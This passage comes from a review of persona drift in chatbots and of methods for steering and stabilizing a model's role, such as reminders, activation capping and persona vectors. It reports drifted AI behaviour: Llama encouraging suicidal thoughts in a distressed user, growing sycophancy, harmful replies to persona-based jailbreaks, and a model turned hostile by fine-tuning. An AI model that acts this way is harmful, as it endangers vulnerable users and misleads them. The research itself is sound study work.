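A model may also drift because it imitates recent messages. Luo and Laban studied "echoing", in which one of two models in a conversation gradually adopts the other's language and opinions. They compared an ordinary transcript with one that labeled each message "self" or "partner" from the reading model's point of view, keeping the messages and their order the same. The new labels reduced drift in all three models, and human checkers found no more echoing. Dilution can't easily explain the difference, since the conversations were equally long, up to 20 messages. Some of the drift seems to have come from confusion about who had said what, which is probably less of a problem when a person chats with a model through a correct chat template.

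A role may also fade because the model starts agreeing more with the user. Post-training rewards agreeable replies, and Leins and colleagues cite evidence that a longer interaction history can make models agree more. This would particularly affect personas that are supposed to disagree, such as a skeptical examiner.

Finally, post-training makes the default assistant the most likely character, so a model may return to it when the evidence for another character weakens. This can be true alongside dilution, which would explain why the role description loses influence but not which character the model adopts instead.

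The direction of drift could help distinguish these causes. Suppose a model playing a blunt critic talks to a user who writes in flowery prose and defends a bad argument. Imitating the user would make the model's writing more flowery, a tendency to agree would make the model accept the argument, and a return to its default behavior would make it polite and balanced.

### Which conversations move a model

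Models can drift even without a system prompt to dilute. Lu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B no system prompt and had three frontier models play users in conversations with them. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved much farther away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

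The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model close to the assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular literary voice moved it away. Part of this relationship may reflect the subject of the whole conversation, not just the latest message, since a question about code usually comes in a conversation about code.

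This drift can be dangerous. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama moved away from the assistant role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. These results therefore give operators of companion or coaching products more reason to test long conversations than operators of coding tools have.

### Long coding sessions

Coding sessions can still change how a model talks about itself. For their benchmark *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the conversation at up to 12 points and asked 23 models five questions about themselves as programmers, such as which programming language they liked best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after part of the session.

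Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 for a drifted reply to 3 for one fully in keeping with the assistant. Ding and colleagues also asked the questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns:

gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the result. Length alone can't explain the gap, because the filler was as long as the real code. Dilution could still contribute if the models gave real code more attention than filler.

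Naming a favorite language is mainly a change in manner, so the benchmark measures something narrower than the loss of a persona. In a larger test, the models' answers to questions about their identity hardly changed. All 23 models read a session written by Claude, so most were continuing another model's conversation. Imitation is therefore a plausible cause, but the result doesn't show how far these models would drift in their own sessions.

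The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions in the collection, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of only 0.165. Five judge models disagreed about whether the average gap was positive, and the combined scores of two of them showed almost no gap. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models aren't uniformly more stable.

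Summarizing the conversation didn't reliably reset the models. Coding agents often replace older messages with a summary when the context gets too long, a step called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for a negligible change. Drift was also present at the first of ten checkpoints in each session and declined slightly afterward. If dilution were the main cause, drift should grow with the conversation and shrink after a summary. The main measurements used a limited window of text, which could hide an effect of length, but the pattern was the same with the full context.

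The real session also made some models worse at following format instructions. When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the four Anthropic models in the main test often broke the rule. Several other models followed it but wrote much longer replies than they did after filler. But deleting the history would remove file names and error messages that the agent needs. When the models had to continue the same task, the real history helped them call tools correctly.

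A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back close to the maximum score. But it included a statement that they had no aesthetic preferences, which all but reveals the expected answer to a question about favorites, and an example of a correctly formatted command. On other formatting tasks, a similar message that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so the reminder seems to be a general reset rather than a specific fix for drift.

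### The tipping formula

Two physicists at George Washington University claim that a formula can predict when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived an early version from a simplified description of attention. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested a later version that represents the prompt, a desirable answer and an undesirable answer as vectors *A*, *B* and *D*. With one prompt and a scaling factor of 1, the formula is:

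*n*\* = [(*A*·*B* − *A*·*D*) / (*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*)] × exp(*A*·*B* − *B*·*B*)

Here *n*\* is the number of desirable steps before the output switches, rounded up. Suppose *A*·*B* is 0.5, *A*·*D* is 0.3, *B*·*B* is 0.6 and *B*·*D* is 0.7. The formula gives 2 × exp(−0.1), or about 1.8, so the output switches after two desirable steps. The model starts with the desirable answer because *A*·*B* is larger than *A*·*D*. But each desirable step makes the context more like *B*, which in this example favors *D*. If *A*·*D* were larger than *A*·*B*, the output would switch immediately.

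The tests were much narrower than the claim. In the February 2026 version, Johnson and Huo used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and predicted only whether a switch would be immediate or delayed. They were right in 16 of 18 cases, but guessing "immediate" every time would have been right in 13. They also made their predictions after the model had generated one token, so the predictions didn't depend on the prompt alone.

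In May, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21, using three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", as prompts. The paper compared this result with a success rate of 50%, which is too low a standard if most switches are immediate. According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate, and works less well with negation, as in "the Earth is not flat".

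None of the models in these prediction tests had the post-training that creates a default assistant. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, makes a similar criticism in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Johnson replies that the models have the same basic design as frontier systems. That is true of their attention mechanism, but Johnson and Huo themselves write that post-training could move the desirable and undesirable answers far enough apart to prevent a switch. Success with base models is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would work on a current assistant.

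Johnson and Huo also cite real conversations with commercial chatbots, but they couldn't calculate the vectors for these models because the activations aren't public. In 207,443 chatbot replies from 19 people's conversations, the strongest predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The conversation's length made almost no difference (1.04). This is further evidence against a simple effect of length, but chatbots that imitate earlier messages would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't confirm the formula.

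The tests didn't involve an assigned role that fades. A researcher could adapt them to an open-weight chat model, using in-character replies as *B* and the default assistant's replies as *D*. Until someone does, operators have no good reason to use the formula as a warning system for persona drift.

### When the software drops the persona

Sometimes a role disappears because the software has stopped sending it to the model. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else after receiving a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check for tasks. It also told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using.

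In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, an October 2026 study of the incident, Fraile Navarro first tested whether the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona and found that they hadn't. When the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, the failure never occurred in 46 tests, including one that replayed the original conversation word for word.

The software had included Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn. On later turns it sent just its own general instructions and the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure, compared with none of 20 when the persona was present throughout. The persona was lost suddenly rather than gradually, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed and 15 heartbeats did no more damage.

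The conversation history could sometimes sustain the persona without Paul's description in the system prompt. When a human conversation full of details about Paul replaced the heartbeat, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions. The human messages differed from the heartbeat in both content and origin, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Putting the description back also brought the persona back, including in all five conversations where the agent had begun to treat Paul as someone else.

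An agent could return to normal conversation without recovering its persona. After the user contradicted the agent, 13 of the 37 affected sessions went back to ordinary conversation. In another test of sessions that seemed to have recovered, Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 agents identified itself primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt. Fraile Navarro had revised the scoring after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both Paul and the underlying model. The original scoring gave a similar result, 0 of 18 compared with 15 of 17.

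The agents tended to call themselves Claude, which fits a return to the default assistant. However, the system prompt still contained the software's own instructions, which may have contributed to the change. The experiments also covered only one model and one software setup. An operator who sees a role vanish suddenly should check the complete request that reaches the model before writing a stronger role description.

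### Reminders

Repeating a role can slow its decline even when the system prompt is still there. Leins and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by simulating a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played the student in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, the same four models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

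Part of that decline may come from changes of topic. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has moved on from a difficult lesson may have fewer occasions to show symptoms. The comparison with reminders is still useful because every version began with the same scenario.

Leins and colleagues either repeated the full persona or told the model in two sentences to remember it. They did this at three fixed times or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. In another version, a separate model checked which symptoms had changed and wrote a specific correction. The table shows the average scores and how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating.

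| Method | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

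Reminding the models only when drift was detected had no clear overall advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder across all the conversations, but the difference wasn't significant when the researchers analyzed students with moderate and severe symptoms separately.

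The specific corrections worked best, but they had an advantage because the model that wrote them received scores for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final result. If the fidgeting score had fallen, for example, a correction could instruct the student to fidget more. Such corrections are useful for keeping particular behaviors stable, but the result doesn't show that a teacher would find the student more convincing.

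The software removed each reminder from the conversation after the next reply, so it directly affected only that reply. With the fixed schedule, the average score fell by about five points between ratings without a reminder, but changed by less than one point with one. The intervals without a reminder include the early decline before any reminders were given, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates their effect. Leaving the reminders in the history might make their effect last longer, but Leins and colleagues didn't test that.

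## How role descriptions compare with other ways of steering a model

A role description is the easiest way to change a model's behavior and one of the least specific. An operator can instead say directly what the model should do. Someone with access to the model's weights can also alter its activations, fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or teach it a new word.

| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | Who can use it |
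|---|---|---|---|
| Role description | The text before the conversation | While the software keeps sending it, though its influence can fade | Anyone |
| Task instructions and examples | The same text | The same | Anyone |
| Activation steering or capping | The activations, at every token | While the extra code is running | Anyone who runs the model on their own machines |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small addition to them | Until someone retrains the model or removes the addition | Anyone with the weights or a provider's training service |
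| A trained new word | The numbers that represent one word | Whenever the prompt contains the word | Anyone with the weights |

### Instructions and examples

The role description "You are a tax lawyer" leaves the model to infer whether the operator wants citations, caution or legal vocabulary. An operator who wants citations can ask for them: "Name the rule behind each deduction and list any facts that would change the answer." This instruction also gives a reader specific things to check in the reply, which the role description does not.

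A role is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask for. In the sepsis example from Ji and colleagues, the words "as a data scientist" led the model to deal with the shortage of sepsis cases. A user who already knew about the shortage could have mentioned it instead.

Examples are another substitute for a role, but small models may not learn much from them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put ten examples of a desired style in the prompt, along with ordinary answers for contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked up the styles quite well. Gemma 3 4B did far worse with the examples than with a new word trained for each style.

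### Prompts against activation methods

Researchers have often promoted activation steering as a more precise alternative to prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

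score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero. A model that talks only about the bridge therefore scores zero. The table shows the average score over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
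| Small trained addition to the weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Only prompting improved substantially with the larger model. The worst method in the table was steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Stronger steering also made answers less relevant to the request with every activation method tested.

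Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis by taking the difference between two averages, so that method's low score matters for personas. The same method did best at detecting whether a passage contained a concept, slightly ahead of asking a model. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar finding by Frising and Balcells, that directions for the Big Five personality traits were effective for detection but weaker for steering. An operator with an open-weight model might therefore do best to steer with a prompt and use a direction to monitor the result.

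Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose sparse autoencoder features by checking them against tagged forum posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. In Gemma 2 9B, this brought the features close to the LoRA score but not to the prompt score. They call feature steering controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production. They also found answers that clearly used the concept but scored zero for it, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking.

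*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained activation changes to imitate the effect of a prompt. On a dataset of persona traits, the best version of this method beat prompting in all three models tested, though prompting did better in some other tests. So prompting's lead in AxBench may be smaller for personas than for topics like bridges.

Activation methods have a clearer advantage when users try to get around an instruction. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to suppress a concept, and these withstood jailbreaks that defeated a prompt with the same purpose. The code that edits the activations keeps running whatever the user writes, while a system prompt is text that a user's message can counteract.

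Prompting also has a running cost, because the prompt is sent with every request. The AxBench-style prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens. For most operators, paying for these tokens is still cheaper than running their own model.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one character trait. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes how to build one for an "unsafe" persona. Like the Assistant Axis, the vector is a difference between two averages, in this case a misaligned model's average activations on unsafe replies minus its average on safe replies to the same questions. The paper then uses the vector to steer a different model, with a multiplier that sets the strength. This allows finer control than adding "very" to a role description. *Persona Dosing* (2026) goes further by letting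 the operator request an average trait score and calibrating the intervention to produce it. But an average can hide large differences between replies, and the paper cites earlier evidence that steering affects some inputs more than others.

Operators usually want several traits at once, which is difficult with steering vectors because their directions overlap. Suppose the vectors for "agreeable" and "conscientious" each have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding both raises the projection on each by 1.5 instead of 1, so the model becomes more agreeable than intended. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding vectors often degrades the output, and proposes adjusting each vector to account for those already applied. In a prompt, an operator can write "agreeable and conscientious", though the model may not give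 both equal weight.

### Activation capping

Steering pushes every reply in the same direction, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues avoided this with activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from its default persona:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one token, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to τ. In the earlier two-number example, *v* was (0.6, 0.8), the default assistant had a projection of 6.2, and the average role had a projection of 1.2. With τ at 5, the default assistant doesn't change, and the average role moves from (2, 0) to (4.28, 3.04), which has a projection of 5.

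Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 earlier replies, and they write that the average default reply falls at about the same point. That is surprising because the default assistant is near the top of the axis. They may have counted percentiles from the assistant's end, which would make the cap much stricter than "25th percentile" suggests.

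Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. A model that responded harmfully to 80% of them before capping would still do so for about 32%. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, grade-school math and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings slightly improved it. But the researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so results on new tasks might be a little worse. With the chosen settings, capping also reduced the harm in the individual conversations they checked, including the one in which Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

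The software applies the cap at every token, so the cap's strength doesn't depend on how far back the system prompt is. But the cap holds the model to the default assistant persona, so it would probably interfere if an operator had assigned the model the role of a pirate. Stabilizing a custom persona would require a separate direction for that persona, which Lu and colleagues didn't test.

### Using a persona only where it helps

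Expert roles improve some kinds of answers and harm others, so an operator might want to apply them selectively. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that learns when to do this without any outside data:

1. The model writes requests that would suit each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each request with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona's answer counts as better only if it wins both times.
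4. A small network, the gate, learns to predict from the request whether a persona will help.
5. A LoRA adapter, a small removable addition to the weights, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona description in the prompt.

For each new request, the gate either turns the adapter on or uses the original model unchanged. For Qwen2.5 7B, training on 600 examples took about 45 minutes on one data-center chip.

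The double comparison was necessary because Mistral was a poor judge of its own answers. When it rated them separately, it gave the math persona's answers the higher rating 68% of the time, although that persona lowered its math score by almost three points out of ten. It apparently gave longer answers higher ratings.

The table compares PRISM with the alternatives. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other figures are percentages.

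| Model | Measure | No added role | Matching role in prompt | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| | MMLU | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 60.3 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.25 | 7.76 |
| | MMLU | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 52.9 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 52.9 |
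| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.90 | 8.99 |
| | MMLU | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 85.5 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.0 |

PRISM had the highest MT-Bench score in all three models. It also kept the original MMLU accuracy, largely by not intervening. In Qwen, the gate turned the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. In every model, a safety role in the prompt worked better than PRISM for refusing harmful requests.

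The MT-Bench gains are less certain than they look in the table, because the benchmark has only 80 questions. If the uncertainties Hu and colleagues report are standard errors, Llama's gain of 0.53 is about three times the standard error of the difference, but Qwen's gain of 0.20 is about equal to it. The gate made the right choice 68.8% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common option in Qwen's training examples. In the two reasoning models, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, so PRISM changed little.

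An operator without access to the weights could try a simpler version, in which ordinary software adds a role to requests for advice but not to factual questions. Hu and colleagues didn't test this. Their prompting method always added a role, even in categories where the role did harm.

### Training a character into the weights

Developers can also train a persona into a model so that the prompt doesn't need to describe it. One method is context distillation, which trains the model to answer without a system prompt as it would with one. This saves tokens on every request, but Hu and colleagues warn that it permanently changes the model's behavior, including on tasks where the persona is unwanted.

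In the "adapter always on" column, Qwen lost 4.3 points on MMLU, while Llama and Mistral lost almost nothing. The damage therefore varies between models, and an operator has to measure it in the one they plan to use. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and they were trained to give better answers rather than to play a memorable character, so the results are weak evidence of how well training would preserve an unusual persona.

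Training can also affect behavior that the examples don't cover. Training on insecure code made a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and training on ethical advice made Claude Sonnet 4 better behaved as an agent. A role description can have unintended effects too, but an operator can delete it in minutes. A trained character is a better choice for a company that needs the same persona in every conversation and can afford to test it thoroughly.

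### New words as controls

Training a new word changes far less of the model than fine-tuning does. Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to Gemma 3 4B's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent each new word. The training requests ended with "Give me a [new word] answer", and the replies showed the desired style. They used 2,100 training examples for each word and 100 test questions.

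They measured how much of the distance between the model's usual answers and the training examples the word covered:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

The model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. Across seven styles, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The exception was a word for long answers, which closed only 36%.

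Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to describe in English what each new word meant. Replacing each word with its description in the prompt closed 83% of the gap on average, so ordinary language was almost as effective with the right wording. For one style, frequent use of the word "like", the description closed only 32%.

Some of the model's synonyms would not have occurred to a person. For the new word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained that model on the new word. An operator could not have foreseen this effect from the prompt's wording.

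A new word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and operators can combine it with other words or negate it. But it is still text, so later messages could presumably override it like any other instruction. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test new words in long conversations.

### When system prompts give stable results

Some papers reviewed by Neumann and colleagues report that explicit priorities, several layers of instructions and instruction hierarchies help keep a model's behavior consistent, and that the effects can carry over to new subjects and longer conversations. Others report that models violate explicit constraints, become less consistent as the number of guidelines grows, and change their behavior when someone reorders the instructions or adds social cues to the user's message.

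The review found the same split over personas. Many papers present them as a core use of system prompts, while others call them brittle or find that their effect "might largely be random". Papers also disagree about whether fine-tuning or prompting performs better.

Neumann and colleagues recorded what papers from 2022 to 2025 claimed, but not how large the effects were. Some of the contradictions may arise only because the papers tested different models and tasks. Even so, an operator cannot tell from a general finding whether a particular role will work in a particular product.

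### Testing a role prompt

The problems in the studies of roles and threats suggest the following test:

1. Decide what the role should improve and how to score it before reading any replies.
2. Run the task without the role, keeping the rest of the system prompt. Also run it with neutral text of the same length, in case any extra text would help as much.
3. Write about five paraphrases of the role and test them all.
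4. Use many different questions, and repeat at least some of them to measure run-to-run variation.
5. Choose the best wording on one set of questions and measure it on another.
6. Test the role again late in long conversations. Count each conversation once, because replies in the same conversation influence one another.
7. Save the prompt, settings, questions and exact model version, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

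### How many runs a 5-point difference takes

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a role, and an operator wants to know whether the role raises this to 75%. If each run uses a different question, the usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

runs per prompt = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. In this case, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 runs with the role and 1,250 without it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 runs per prompt, and detecting one from 90% to 95% takes about 430.

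With only 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points, so the operator would have about a one in eight chance of detecting the 5-point gain. Many published tests are no bigger. One of the safety tests that Hu and colleagues used has 79 prompts, so the gain from the "safety monitor" role is 14 prompts. That gain is fairly convincing, but a 5-point rise on the same test would be almost no evidence of a real effect.

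Asking the same questions with both prompts usually reduces the number needed, because hard questions are hard with or without the role. The number of questions then depends on two kinds of variation:

questions = 7.85 × (*s*² + 2*w*/*r*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, *s* is the standard deviation of the role's true effect across questions, *w* is the average run-to-run variance of one answer, and *r* is the number of runs per question with each prompt. The table uses invented values of 20 points for *s* and 0.10 for *w*. An operator should estimate the real values from a small trial.

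| Runs per question with each prompt | Questions needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 754 | 1,508 |
| 5 | 252 | 2,520 |
| 25 | 151 | 7,550 |

Repeating questions makes sense when good questions are scarce, but new questions are a more efficient use of runs. Even with unlimited repeats, the operator would need 126 questions, because repeats don't reduce *s*.

If scores for paraphrases of the same role have a standard deviation of 3 points, testing only one paraphrase adds a 3-point error that more runs won't remove. Averaging over five paraphrases reduces this error to about 1.3 points. Testing five different roles and reporting the best requires a stricter significance threshold. With the Bonferroni correction, the number of runs needed per prompt rises from 1,250 to about 1,860.

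A retest after a model update can be smaller if the operator only needs to catch serious failures. About 350 runs on each version are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The operator should also rerun the no-role baseline, because a new model may do the task equally well without the role.
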